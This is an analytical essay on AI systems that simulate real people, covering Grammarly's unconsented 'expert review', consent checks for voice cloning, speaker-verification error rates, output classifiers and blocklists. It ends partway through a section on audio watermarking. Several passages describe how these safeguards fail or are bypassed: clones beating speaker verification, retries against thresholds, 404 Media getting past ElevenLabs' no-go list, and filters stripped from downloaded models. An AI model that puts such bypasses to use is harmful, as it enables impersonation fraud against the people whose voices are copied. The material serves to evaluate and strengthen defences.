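Few people would take a flirting chatbot's replies for Swift's considered views, but much of the value of professional advice depends on who gives it. In August 2025 Grammarly, a writing assistant with about 40 million daily users, launched "expert review" for its paying customers. When a customer uploaded a draft, the tool displayed a message that it was "applying ideas from" named experts and put comments beside the text under their names. The experts included the novelist Stephen King, the journalist Kara Swisher and Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist who writes about privacy. Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion, described as "inspired" by the expert, with a button to insert an example. The tool is a borderline case of live simulation because customers could not converse with the experts, but it did respond immediately to whatever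 text it received.

Grammarly used these people's identities without asking or telling them. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) reports that the tool also used those of dead writers and academics. A disclaimer that the experts had no affiliation with the company appeared a few hundred words down a support page.

Newton tried the tool on a colleague's article about a protest at OpenAI. Under the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, it suggested that the colleague open with sensory details such as "chalk dust in the air". The tip credited to Swisher, whom Newton knows well, was to add a digression, and it was nothing like the blunt advice she gives him. PC Gamer's *First Grammarly cloned me without permission* (2026) describes a clearer error, in which the tool credited Sean Hollister,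 an editor at The Verge, with advice to add context that the draft already gave elsewhere. A writer whom Hollister had edited knew that he dislikes that kind of repetition, but published articles do not show what an editor cut.

After the first complaints, the company, now called Superhuman, let experts opt out by email. Within days, on 11 March 2026, Angwin filed a proposed class action in New York, and the company withdrew the feature the same week. According to extracts in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* (2026), Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said the company would rethink how to give experts control over the way it represents them, and called the legal claims meritless. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed no ruling as of June.

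Angwin relies on the right of publicity, including a 1909 New York statute that forbids using a living person's name for trade without written consent. A name is enough for that claim, so she does not need a new law about deepfakes. Newton concedes that ordinary chatbots do something similar whenever a user asks for an edit in his style. He thinks Grammarly's version is worse, though by less than he would like, because the company chose the names, built a product around them and charged for it. That distinction is sound, because a chatbot user names Newton and knows the result is only a guess, whereas Grammarly's customers had not asked for anyone in particular.

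A week after the lawsuit, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI writing, offered a paid version of the same idea to Wes Fenlon, a PC Gamer editor whose name Grammarly had used. For a one-time fee of $2,000, he would describe his editing principles and review sample outputs until they sounded like him. The result would be a template that runs on GPT-4.1. Others had already signed, among them the television producer Greg Altman, whose template is for critiquing comedy sketches. Fenlon found the offer insulting, but it fixes much of what was wrong with Grammarly's tool, since the subject agrees, supplies knowledge that published work leaves out and can reject bad samples. Its weak point is that he would be paid once for an unlimited number of future answers that he would never see.

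### Why a plausible wrong answer harms the subject

If every customer had read Grammarly's disclaimer, they would have known that Angwin did not write the comments. They would still have had reason to think that the comments reflected what she would advise, because otherwise her name would serve no purpose. A listener who knows that a machine is talking can still form a false belief about the person it simulates, because disclosure doesn't show whether the answer is accurate.

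The mistake is harder to catch when the advice is plausible. Customers would blame the software if a simulated Angwin recommended more exclamation marks, but they are more likely to believe a bland tip. Studies of digital twins suggest that errors will usually be bland, because the answers drift towards the model's defaults and what is typical of similar people, losing the opinions that set a person apart. Some twins of ordinary survey participants objected less to targeted advertising than the participants did. A simulated Angwin with the same tendency would be wrong about the topic she is best known for.

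Bad advice harms the person whose name is on it. Angwin's complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), describes a customer who follows the advice, gets a bad grade or a poor evaluation at work, and thinks less of her. In LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026), she describes edits under her name that made sentences worse and more complex. Because she earns a living from her judgement, this damages her even if no customer believed she wrote the advice herself.

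She also had little chance of correcting it. Newton learned from a news report that the tool used his name, and when he tried to summon his own double, it never appeared. Kaitlyn Tiffany of *The Atlantic* pasted in articles she had written, then fake ones written by a chatbot, and also failed. A person misquoted in a newspaper can find the misquotation, but a chatbot can misrepresent its subject in thousands of private conversations.

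Grammarly put Angwin's name beside the comment, whereas a critic or biographer who gets someone wrong is responsible for the wrong guess. J.W. Brewer, a commenter on Language Log, argues that a company could lawfully sell edits based on the rules in Strunk and White's style guide without paying the authors' heirs. He adds that "inspired by" conventionally means that someone has not authorised a work, but Grammarly showed the word "inspired" only after a click.

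The harm a wrong answer does depends on what the user already knows. An employee rehearsing a pay talk will notice when the simulated boss says something out of character, and can ignore it. A student who has never read Angwin has nothing to compare the advice with. For users like that student, a chatbot should show the passage behind each answer and, where the subject wrote nothing on the point, say so instead of guessing.

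## Checking consent before a voice or face is copied

Copying a voice or a face usually takes a recording or a photograph, so the provider can refuse until the requester shows that the person in it has given permission. Some providers accept the requester's word, while others ask the person being copied to speak or to sit in front of a camera. A chatbot can give advice as Julia Angwin from her name alone, and its provider has no practical way to check whether she agreed.

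### A ticked box

In the simplest scheme, the requester uploads audio and ticks a box stating that they have the right to clone the voice. The provider does not check this claim. It only keeps a record that the account holder made it, which may help the provider close the account later but does not show whose voice it copied.

The best evidence on how many companies ask for little more than a ticked box comes from *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in March 2025 by Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products. Its investigators tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio with six companies' tools. Four companies, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, asked only for a ticked box or a similar statement, according to IT Brew (2025). Descript made the investigators record a consent statement, but Consumer Reports found that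 check easy to get round. Resemble AI's safeguards were also stronger than a ticked box, but not reliable. The test was small, with six tools and one voice, but a single attempt is enough to show that a company has no check.

Consumer Reports does not seem to have repeated the test, though at least one of the four companies has since changed its rules. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026), working with law students at UCLA, asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. It alleged that the company relied on "little more than a self-attestation checkbox". At the time, developers who used Speechify's service could clone a voice by sending the speaker's name and email address. Seventeen days after the complaint, the company announced that it would require proof of consent. It switched off the old method for every developer on 23 September,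 according to its notice *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*. In the notice, Speechify calls unchecked cloning a safety liability and doesn't mention the complaint. Voices that customers had already cloned still work, including any cloned without permission.

Outsiders still can't tell how well the newer checks perform. In letters from the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan asked ElevenLabs and other companies for figures on this. She asked ElevenLabs how many attempts at cloning without consent it had caught before generating the voice, how many it had caught only afterwards, and whether it requires audio recorded in real time.

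### A fixed sentence

OpenAI and Microsoft require a consent recording, in which the voice's owner reads a statement permitting the clone. OpenAI allows only approved customers to create a voice this way, and they submit two files. The first is the consent recording, for which OpenAI supplies a one-sentence script in 16 languages. The second is a sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to imitate. OpenAI rejects the request if the owner departs from the script in any way or if the two recordings have different speakers. It stores the consent recording under a reference number, so the customer can try several samples from the same person without asking for consent again.

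An approved customer can use the finished voice with GPT-Live. Most users of that model hear a preset voice, but an approved business can make it speak as a particular person.

Microsoft asks for a more specific statement, in which speakers give their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice. The customer enters both names separately, must match them to the recording, and can't change them later. Microsoft then uses the statement to check that the same person recorded the training audio. According to Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project*, customers creating one of its higher-quality professional voices must also state the intended uses, which must agree with an earlier application.

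OpenAI's English consent sentence permits OpenAI to make a synthetic model of the voice, but names neither the speaker nor the customer. If an actor reads it for an audiobook publisher, the recording would therefore suit any other customer equally well. OpenAI reduces this risk by tying each stored consent to one customer's project. Microsoft's statement covers only one company, so a second company would need a new recording. Neither statement sets a purpose or an end date, so both fall well short of the limited consent that an open-ended live simulation calls for.

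A more basic weakness of a fixed consent sentence is that everyone knows it in advance. A dishonest requester can take as much time as they need to obtain or fake a reading of it, and the provider has to rely on software to detect the deception.

### How software compares two voices

Speaker verification is software that scores whether two recordings come from the same speaker. It computes a speaker embedding for each recording, then the cosine similarity of these two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*:

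cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The formula multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths. With lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so they point in almost the same direction, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. The provider chooses a threshold, and the software accepts any pair that scores above it.

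Two recordings of one person never match exactly. The microphone, the room and the speaker's mood all affect the sound, so an honest person can fail the voice check. ElevenLabs tells customers to use similar equipment and a similar tone for both recordings, and Microsoft gives much the same advice. A lower match threshold reduces these failures, but it also lets through more strangers who happen to sound like the speaker.

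Suppose a service gets 10,000 cloning requests a month. In 9,900 of them the voice's owner reads the sentence, and in the other 100 an impostor reads it in their natural voice. The rates below are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | False accept rate | False reject rate | Impostors accepted | Owners rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5% | 1% | 5 | 99 |
| 0.70 | 0.5% | 8% | 0.5 | 792 |

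Each month, the stricter setting stops four or five more impostors and rejects 693 more owners, or about 154 for each additional impostor. It may still be the better choice, since a rejected owner can try again and a cloned voice can be used to steal a family's savings. If every attempt were independent, only about five of the 9,900 owners would fail three times in a row. In practice, some would keep failing, for example because they had a cold.

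Retries help impostors as well. Someone with a 0.5% chance of passing on each attempt has about a 9.5% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Limiting attempts therefore matters about as much as the threshold does. ElevenLabs makes customers who fail all their attempts wait 24 hours, unless its support staff reset the check.

These rates assume that impostors speak naturally. An impostor with a clone of the owner's voice is harder to detect, because the clone was built to produce a matching embedding. In the ZONOS3-Mini tests, clones matched a reference clip about as well as real recordings did. If clones pass as often as owners do, the service would accept 92 of every 100 clones at the stricter threshold. If 20 of the 100 impostors had clones, it would accept about 19 impostors a month instead of one every two months. Raising the threshold further would not help, because it would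 reject owners as often as clones.

Hassan's letter to ElevenLabs cites BBC and Vice reports in which cloned voices got past the voice checks that banks use to identify customers.

A voice match still has some value for a cloning service, even though a clone can defeat it. An impostor who defeats it this way already has a clone and gains only a better or more convenient one. The check mainly stops people who have a clip of someone's voice but lack the skill or patience to run an open model themselves.

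### A fresh sentence

ElevenLabs addresses the problem of prepared readings with what it calls a voice captcha. Its *Professional Voice Cloning quickstart* describes how to make its higher-quality clones. The customer uploads audio samples, with at least 30 minutes recommended, and selects one speaker if there are several. The customer then requests an image of several lines of text, the voice's owner reads them aloud, and the customer submits the recording. Training starts only after the check succeeds. A customer who can't complete it, perhaps because the voice's owner is visually impaired, can ask for a manual review, and support staff decide which documents they need in each case.

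The company also forbids customers to make a professional clone of anyone else's voice, even with that person's consent. According to ElevenLabs' *Professional Voice Cloning*, the other person has to create the clone in their own account and can then share it by a private link. This is a stronger protection than the captcha because the person whose voice is copied has to request the clone. An employer who wants a clone of an employee's voice has to get the employee to take part.

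It is less clear how much of this applies to instant clones, which are more useful to fraudsters because they need only a minute or two of audio. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* describes a captcha for both types, but elsewhere the company lists verification as a condition only for the professional tool. Consumer Reports encountered no captcha when it cloned a colleague's voice in 2025, and nobody outside ElevenLabs appears to have published a test since.

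Under the system Speechify introduced in September 2026, a developer gives the speaker's full name and receives a phrase that works once and expires after a short period. The speaker reads it aloud. Speechify transcribes the reading, checks that the words match the phrase and the speaker matches the voice sample, and keeps the recording as evidence of consent. A misread phrase and a mismatched speaker produce different error messages.

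A fresh phrase prevents anyone from reusing an old recording, and a deadline leaves less time to edit one together. Neither does much to stop a speech generator, which can read new text faster than a person can. ElevenLabs concedes that its check cannot guarantee that the recording belongs to the requester, "only that the requester was present and actively participating". If software read the phrase, the check may not prove even that.

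Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, proposes a consent check in *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025). For each request, a language model writes a new sentence that states the speaker's consent and names the cloning model. The speaker reads it into a microphone and cannot upload a file instead. Speech recognition software checks the words, and the system then clones the voice from the same recording.

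Hugging Face's system clones the voice from the consent recording itself, so it doesn't need speaker verification. Most of the other schemes do, because they use one recording as evidence of consent and copy another. An impostor who played a clone into the microphone would only get a copy of a clone they already had. Hugging Face also suggests a variant that clones from separately uploaded files, which would need speaker verification. Because the company publishes the code for others to adapt, anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the consent step.

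All of these methods need a living speaker who can read aloud. Hugging Face lists people who have lost the ability to speak among those who benefit most from cloning, but they may have only old recordings. ElevenLabs' manual review might help them. The family of the late James Earl Jones gave permission for his voice in *Fortnite*, and no recording check could have confirmed that permission. A provider that accepts only a fresh reading in effect bars a grieving child from cloning a dead parent's voice, whatever the parent wanted.

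### A live capture tied to one account

Google films users before creating their avatars, which are digital doubles that appear in generated videos with the user's face and voice. In June 2026 it began offering avatars more widely to paying users of its Gemini app, according to Android Authority's *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone* (2026). Google limits the feature to adults, according to its *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*, and the rollout initially excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A user who starts on a computer scans a code with a phone and lets the app use the phone's camera and microphone. The user then reads a series of numbers aloud, looks straight at the camera, and turns their head right and left. Android Authority found that this took a couple of minutes.

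The movements and numbers make it harder to substitute a photograph or an old clip, and the person on camera is the person Google copies. Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar* explains that the company may use the data to verify that a real person is giving permission. It does not describe any check against an identity document. The capture is therefore evidence that the person on camera took part, but it doesn't prove that they are the person named on the account.

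Google stores the face and voice recordings in the user's account and may use them, and data derived from them, for safety work that includes human reviewers. It does not use them to identify anyone. The user can see which services have used the avatar and can delete the recordings at any time. Google deletes them automatically after three years without use. Deleting them prevents new videos but does not remove published ones. YouTube keeps a separate avatar with its own recordings, so a user who wants to withdraw completely has to delete both.

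Because only the account's owner can use the avatar, a stranger would have to take over the account to misuse it. Ordinary account security, such as a strong password, therefore also protects the person's face. Google applies the same restriction in Vids, its video editor for work. *Create, edit and star in videos with two Google Vids updates* (Luk, 2026) describes users uploading a selfie and a short voice recording. If "uploading" means sending existing files, that check is weaker than the guided capture.

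Gemini avatars appear in finished videos, which the user can watch before sharing, not in live conversations. The same capture could equally be used to create a live double, whose words the user could not check first.

### Sora and the limits of opting in

OpenAI launched Sora 2 and its video app on 30 September 2025 with a rule that no living person's face or voice should appear unless that person had opted in. People opted in through a feature called "cameo", which OpenAI later renamed "characters". Users still made videos of Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in.

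On 20 October OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Association of Talent Agents and two large talent agencies. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* reports that the company strengthened its safeguards against copying a voice or likeness without express consent, and promised to handle complaints "expeditiously". The families of the comedians Robin Williams and George Carlin had also complained, but the opt-in rule did not cover people who had died.

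The Cranston videos were probably made without anyone faking his consent. A video model trained on footage of a famous actor can reproduce him without an upload, so checking uploads does not prevent this. To enforce an opt-in rule for famous people, a provider also has to screen requests and generated output.

The controls were good for people who opted in. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), the owner of a character decided who could use it and could withdraw that permission at any time. Owners could see, delete or report any video that included their character, even other users' drafts. They could also turn on stricter limits, for example on embarrassing situations. None of the voice-cloning schemes gives the subject such a clear view of what other people do with the copy.

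This kind of oversight is hard to apply to live simulation, which produces no drafts. The nearest equivalent would be to send the subject a transcript of every conversation, but that would also reveal what listeners said in private.

By then OpenAI also let users turn photographs of family and friends into videos if they attested that the people shown had consented, so consent again rested on a ticked box. OpenAI partly made up for this by setting stricter limits on what users could do with these photographs than with characters. It also automatically blocked depictions of famous people that they had not approved through a character. One reason for the difference may be that software can recognise a celebrity from public pictures, whereas recognising a private person would require a database of everyone's faces, which few people would want OpenAI to build. But private people also have no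 agents or union to negotiate for them, so they depended most on the honesty of whoever had their picture.

Sora closed by 26 April 2026, less than seven months after its launch. The closure stopped new videos, but the people shown in old ones could presumably no longer use the app to find them, and they already had no control over copies that users had downloaded.

### Voices that resemble someone without copying them

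In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o with a voice called Sky, which many listeners thought sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. Johansson said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked her the previous September to voice ChatGPT, that she had declined, and that he had approached her agent again two days before the demonstration. Altman posted the single word "her" on the day of the event. OpenAI withdrew the voice and said it was the natural speaking voice of another professional actress, whom the company had cast before it contacted Johansson.

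If OpenAI's account is right, Sky would pass every check described so far. The actress had agreed to let OpenAI use her voice, and her consent recording would have matched her samples. Johansson could still object that OpenAI had gone looking for a voice like hers after she refused.

At NPR's request, researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with recordings of about 600 actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others, though some of the software ranked Anne Hathaway or Keri Russell closer still. This supports the listeners who noticed a resemblance. But a rule against resemblance alone would be unfair to the actress behind Sky, who has as much right as Johansson to earn a living from her natural voice. In the Bette Midler case, the court objected to deliberate imitation for a commercial purpose. Applying that test to Sky would require evidence of why OpenAI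 chose the voice, which an audio comparison can't provide.

OpenAI's new Prompt-to-Voice method creates a voice without a human speaker. Any developer who uses the company's models can create a GPT-Live voice by listing qualities such as pitch, accent, age and raspiness, without submitting a sample or a consent recording. OpenAI stores the voice and its description, and lets each organisation create up to 100 voices this way. It tells developers to describe qualities and not to ask for an imitation of a named person or a fictional character.

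A few adjectives fit thousands of people, so a description is a poor way to copy a particular colleague. It could be enough to convince a listener who already expects that colleague, as the Ferrari executive expected Vigna. OpenAI warns that generated voices aren't guaranteed to be unique, so one may also resemble a real person by accident.

Speaker verification is badly suited to catching such resemblances. A consent check compares two recordings, but to protect people who never submitted one, the provider would have to compare each new voice with a whole list. Suppose the list holds 1,000 people and the software wrongly matches 0.5% of unrelated pairs, as at the stricter threshold above. Each new voice would then match five people on average, and more than 99% of new voices would match at least one. To wrongly block only 1% of new voices, the provider would need an error rate of about one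 in 100,000 comparisons, and a threshold that strict would miss many deliberate imitations.

The instructions that accompany a voice can be better evidence of impersonation than the sound. OpenAI advises developers to put the voice description in GPT-Live's instructions, next to the role the model should play. A warm, slightly husky voice that answers as a hotel receptionist gives nobody much reason to object. If the instructions also tell the model to answer as Scarlett Johansson, the provider can see her name there and require her consent before the first call.

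## Filters that stop unapproved voices and faces

The provider checks consent before the conversation begins, but it must also make sure the model keeps to the approved voice throughout. In OpenAI's 2024 tests, GPT-4o sometimes switched to the tester's own voice. OpenAI linked some of these incidents to very short, often inaudible recordings, which the model received when someone coughed or used the app hands-free while driving.

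GPT-4o could imitate a user's voice because the same network takes in audio and generates speech. OpenAI had trained it to match a sample of the preset voice placed in its instructions, but it also receives the user's voice as audio and can match that instead. A chain of separate models doesn't have this fault, because the speech synthesiser never receives the user's audio.

OpenAI responded with a second model, a classifier that checks GPT-4o's speech during generation and blocks the output if the voice doesn't match the chosen preset. The classifier doesn't have to identify the speaker, so it protects private individuals just as well as celebrities, and OpenAI doesn't need recordings of either.

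### Callers cut off by mistake

OpenAI published the classifier's recall, the share of real deviations it caught, and its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| About 20 other widely spoken languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

The classifier caught every deviation in these tests. About one alarm in 25 was false in English, and about one in 20 in the other languages. Each false alarm ended a user's conversation even though the model was using the right voice.

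These figures don't show how many users are cut off by mistake, because precision depends on how common wrong voices are in the test. Suppose OpenAI tested 1,000 conversations with a wrong voice and 1,000 without. A precision of 0.96 would then mean about 42 false alarms among the 1,000 normal conversations. If the wrong voice turned up in only one real conversation in 1,000, the same classifier would cut off 100 of every 100,000 conversations correctly and about 4,200 by mistake. If OpenAI's test instead had the same mix as real use, there would be about four mistakes per 100,000. OpenAI did not publish the mix, but it acknowledged that the system disconnected more conversations than necessary when people weren't speaking English.

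The claim of perfect recall is also limited to "meaningful" deviations. OpenAI tested the filter on other preset voices, clips in which the model had picked up a voice from the prompt, and assorted human speakers. A preset voice that takes on a politician's accent and rhythm, which OpenAI's specification arguably allows, would be harder to catch.

### What OpenAI reports about GPT-Live

Preset voices are still the main control in 2026. ChatGPT offers nine with GPT-Live, and OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* lists 21 more for developers, four of them generated and the rest natural. The developer picks the voice when the session starts, and neither the developer nor the caller can change it during that session.

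OpenAI's GPT-Live system card of July 2026 describes tests in which internal and external red teamers tried to make the model misbehave in several languages. They worked without the surrounding filters to see what the model would do by itself. They began with a version that had no safety training and ran two more rounds as OpenAI added safeguards. Their attacks included impersonation, scams, speaker identification, voices that sound like children and distorted audio. Based on the early findings, OpenAI decided to concentrate on areas such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. It described voice cloning and impersonation as "policy-compliant by default".

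That is good news, since it suggests that GPT-Live doesn't readily copy voices even with the filters off. But the card doesn't give the number of attempts or the success rate. It is also unclear whether "impersonations" includes playing a named person in a preset voice, which requires no copying. The card doesn't describe a voice classifier or give precision or recall for one, and the launch announcement mentions only unspecified safeguards against imitating a real person's voice. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI now cuts off fewer callers by mistake than in 2024.

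The card does include scores for what the model says. On difficult prompts taken from real users, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for handling illicit behaviour safely, compared with 0.74 for the older voice model. That category may include some fraud, but OpenAI does not report fraud separately.

When an approved customer runs GPT-Live in a voice built from a recording, a classifier would have to compare the output with that voice. It would therefore pass any stolen voice that had got through the consent check.

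### Judging a voice from one second of speech

A live filter has to decide after a second or two, without the full recording that a filter on finished audio can use, and speaker verification gets much worse on clips that short. Researchers usually report its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where it accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right person. *Recursive Attentive Pooling for Extracting Speaker Embeddings from Multi-Speaker Recordings* (2024) measured this rate on recordings cut to different lengths.

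| Length of both recordings | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 16.4% |
| 2 seconds | 5.2% |
| 3 seconds | 2.7% |
| 5 seconds | 1.4% |
| 10 seconds | 1.2% |

*Beyond Short Segments* (2026) reports that its improved system had an error rate of 8.3% on one-second clips, compared with 18.4% for its standard system.

A provider has an easier task than these tests suggest, because only the outgoing speech is short and the provider can keep as much audio of the approved voice as it likes. *DAME* (2026) includes a similar test, with five seconds of reference speech and one second of new speech. The error rate was 4.3% for an ordinary system and 3.3% for one trained for short clips. A preset voice probably varies less than a living person's, which should reduce errors further.

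Even a 3.3% error rate is too high for a filter that checks every second. A ten-minute call has 600 checks, so the filter would raise about 20 false alarms. If it ended the call only after three failed checks in a row, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly end about 2% of ten-minute calls and catch a real change of voice within three seconds about 90% of the time. The errors aren't independent, since a laugh or a whisper can spoil several seconds together, so it would wrongly end more calls than that. Three seconds is also long enough for an unapproved voice to say a short sentence, such as "Hi, it's Maria, have you got a minute?", before the filter ends the call.

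A voice can also change slowly. *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (2026) describes shifts that are often imperceptible at any one moment but add up over an utterance. Its method compares every pair of speaker embeddings taken from short, overlapping stretches of speech. A filter that compared each second only with the one before could miss this drift. Comparing each second with the original approved sample avoids that problem.

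### Delay, steering and ending the call

The provider can wait for the check before it plays the speech, or play the speech at once and stop it if the check fails. ElevenLabs offers both options to companies that build voice agents on its platform. Its blocking mode typically adds 200 to 500 milliseconds before each reply. In its streaming mode, the agent starts talking immediately, and the listener may hear a fragment, often under half a second, before the system ends the call. GPT-4o took 320 milliseconds on average to reply, so blocking like this could more than double that pause.

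Waiting for the filter improves accuracy as well as safety. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes the same choice for developers who use Amazon's cloud service for text. The default mode holds each piece of the reply until the filter has scanned it, which Amazon says is slower but more accurate.

Delays do more harm in full-duplex speech, because a "mhmm" that arrives half a second late sounds like an interruption. Uberti and Malkani explain that GPT-Live has to deliver every frame of audio on schedule, and that any delay can become an audible pause. OpenAI therefore runs speech on a fast path, separate from tools and other application work, so that a slow task can't stall the conversation. This also means that a developer's safety check doesn't hold up speech unless the developer builds it to do so. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* tells developers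 who need to approve speech before anyone hears it to put the check in the part of their own system that plays the audio.

Most developers' checks cover only the words, not the voice. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes filters for the company's earlier speech models that check the transcript every 100 characters by default. Because a model writes a sentence faster than it speaks it, such a filter can often cut the sentence off before the listener hears it. The filter can catch a simulation that introduces itself as Benedetto Vigna, but not a cloned voice that never gives a name.

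For milder problems, the developer can send GPT-Live a correction during the call, such as an instruction to stop claiming to be Maria. OpenAI warns that this cannot take back what the listener has already heard. An instruction to open with a disclosure is also unreliable, because GPT-Live may reword the greeting or say nothing. When the exact wording matters, OpenAI recommends that the developer play a recorded clip and hold back the model's speech while it plays. A company that must tell callers they are talking to AI would be wise to do this.

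OpenAI also tells developers to block the forbidden action itself, for instance by refusing to change a booking the caller doesn't own. This is sound advice for a booking assistant, but in a payment fraud an accounts clerk makes the transfer in another system. The simulation's provider therefore has no action to block and can only stop the conversation.

### Lists of blocked voices

A company that lets customers upload recordings can't limit everyone to a few preset voices, but it can block particular people's voices if it decides in advance whose to block. ElevenLabs began doing so after calls imitating Biden's voice went out to New Hampshire voters in January 2024. According to GZERO Media, the caller had made the voice with ElevenLabs' software. The company banned the account and in February added a list of "no-go" voices, which covered candidates for president or prime minister in the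 United States and Britain.

The list failed an outside test almost at once. By 11 March 2024, when Boing Boing (2024) wrote about the result, the technology news site 404 Media had used a simple workaround to clone the voices of Biden, Donald Trump, Taylor Swift and California governor Gavin Newsom on ElevenLabs. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* notes that an account cost a dollar for the first month and that about a minute of audio was enough to clone a voice.

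ElevenLabs had meant to stop this, but its voice matching failed. Software that recognises a blocked voice has to cope with altered recordings, and people can keep altering them until one gets through. The classifier on GPT-4o is in a stronger position because it checks the output, which has to sound like the preset voice however a user disguises the input.

ElevenLabs has since widened the list. An earlier version of its *What are No-Go Voices?* covered political figures, including those in American and British elections, while the newer wording covers "prominent public figures". *An update on our preparation for elections* says the list includes hundreds of candidates, officials, other political figures and celebrities, and that the company monitors and acts against users who try to generate blocked voices. ElevenLabs also collects contact and payment details from everyone who clones a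 voice. These are improvements, and the 2024 workaround may no longer work, but no outsider appears to have published a repeat of the test.

A longer list would still leave people out. Boing Boing asked at the time why the protection should stop at a few famous people, and adding names does not resolve that objection. Fraudsters have good reason to copy a finance chief, a boss or somebody's grandson, but these people will never be on the list. In 2025, a year after the list began, Consumer Reports used ElevenLabs to clone the voice of a colleague, someone such a list would not cover. Adding names could also block more legitimate users. ElevenLabs blocks clones that "approximate" a listed voice, so it could turn away a professional impressionist or a stranger who happens to sound like a senator.

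The filters are also limited by language and country. According to its help page, ElevenLabs has not finished extending the safeguard to other languages. Smaller providers may have no list. Saygili and colleagues, who built the Turkish system Alania-2, write that they have no specific policy on public figures beyond requiring consent. For instant clones, their only evidence of consent is the customer's own statement.

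### Faces in live video

OpenAI's GPT-Live produces no video, so it can't simulate a person's face in live conversation. Microsoft's interface for live voice agents can stream an avatar along with speech in a standard voice, a customer's custom voice, or a "personal voice" copied from a short sample of a user's speech. Microsoft limits custom and personal voices to customers who apply and qualify, but this check happens before the call and doesn't inspect the call itself.

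Faces should be easier to filter than voices in one respect, because a single clear frame shows the whole face, while recognizing a voice takes seconds of audio. Many avatar systems also need less monitoring. AVTR-1, for example, animates one fixed portrait, so the provider of such a system could check the portrait once, before the call. It would need to inspect the generated frames only if the model could produce a face that nobody had supplied, as Sora did with Bryan Cranston.

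Checking the voice and face separately can still miss an impersonation. An invented face and a preset voice would each pass, but if the model is instructed to answer as Ferrari's chief executive, they could still fool a new employee who has never met Vigna. The provider therefore has to read the instructions too, as it does with voices made from a description. No provider appears to have published error rates for a filter that checks the voice, face and instructions together in live video, or for one that checks live faces alone.

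### Software with no filter

Every control described so far runs on the provider's computers. Someone who downloads PersonaPlex, ZONOS3-Mini or AVTR-1 runs it on their own computer and can leave out any classifier or list that came with it. Training a model to refuse is a little harder to undo than adding a separate filter, but people with the weights can retrain it to comply.

Face-swapping programs, which replace the face in a webcam picture with someone else's, work in the same way as voice converters. The user runs them locally and feeds the result into an ordinary video call, so the video-call company receives what looks like a normal camera feed. A person does the talking, so there is no language model to refuse the role and no transcript for a provider to check.

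The simplest way to keep a filter in place is to keep the model's weights private, as Saygili and colleagues do with Alania-2. This limits what people can do with that model but not with models that others have released. It also means that researchers can't examine the model, and that a person who has lost their voice has to depend on a company to speak.

Some researchers therefore try to protect the recordings. *RVCBench* (2026), which tests how robust voice cloning is across many models, describes defences that "vaccinate" speech before its owner publishes it. They add changes too slight for people to notice, so that a cloning model fails to learn a usable voice. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) describes protection meant to make any clone of the recording fail when speaker verification software compares it with the real person. This would work even against cloning software with no filter, because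 the protection is in the audio itself.

The protection depends on the subject treating a recording before it becomes public, and most public figures already have years of untreated speech online. *Silence-the-Mimic* also assumes that an attacker can only collect published clips, but a fraudster can get an untreated recording by keeping an executive on the phone for a minute. The paper measures success by whether software rejects the clone. That is the right measure for a bank's voice check, but it is less useful for judging the risk to an employee on the phone, who may accept a voice that the software would reject.

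## Watermarks, provenance metadata and detection on live calls

The filters in the previous section run on the provider's computers, but the person who answers a call has only the sound, plus the picture on a video call, to work out who or what is talking. Providers can help by hiding a watermark in generated speech, which is one way to meet Article 50's duty to mark synthetic output. Without a watermark, listeners have to rely on their own ears, use detection software, or ask the caller to do something that a generator handles badly.

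### How a watermark gets into speech

*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) introduced AudioSeal, a system from Meta that later studies often use for comparison. One of its two neural networks, the generator, takes a stretch of speech and produces a faint extra waveform of the same length, which the provider adds to the speech before sending it out. The mark follows the loudness of the speech, because people don't notice a quiet sound that coincides with a louder one at a similar pitch. In the paper's tests, the mark carried about one four-hundredth of the energy of the speech. Listeners rated the marked recordings 77 out of 100 for quality, and the originals about 80.

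The detector gives each sample of the audio, 16,000 of them a second, a number *D* between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain the mark. To judge a whole clip of *T* samples, software takes the average:

score = (*D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*_T) / *T*

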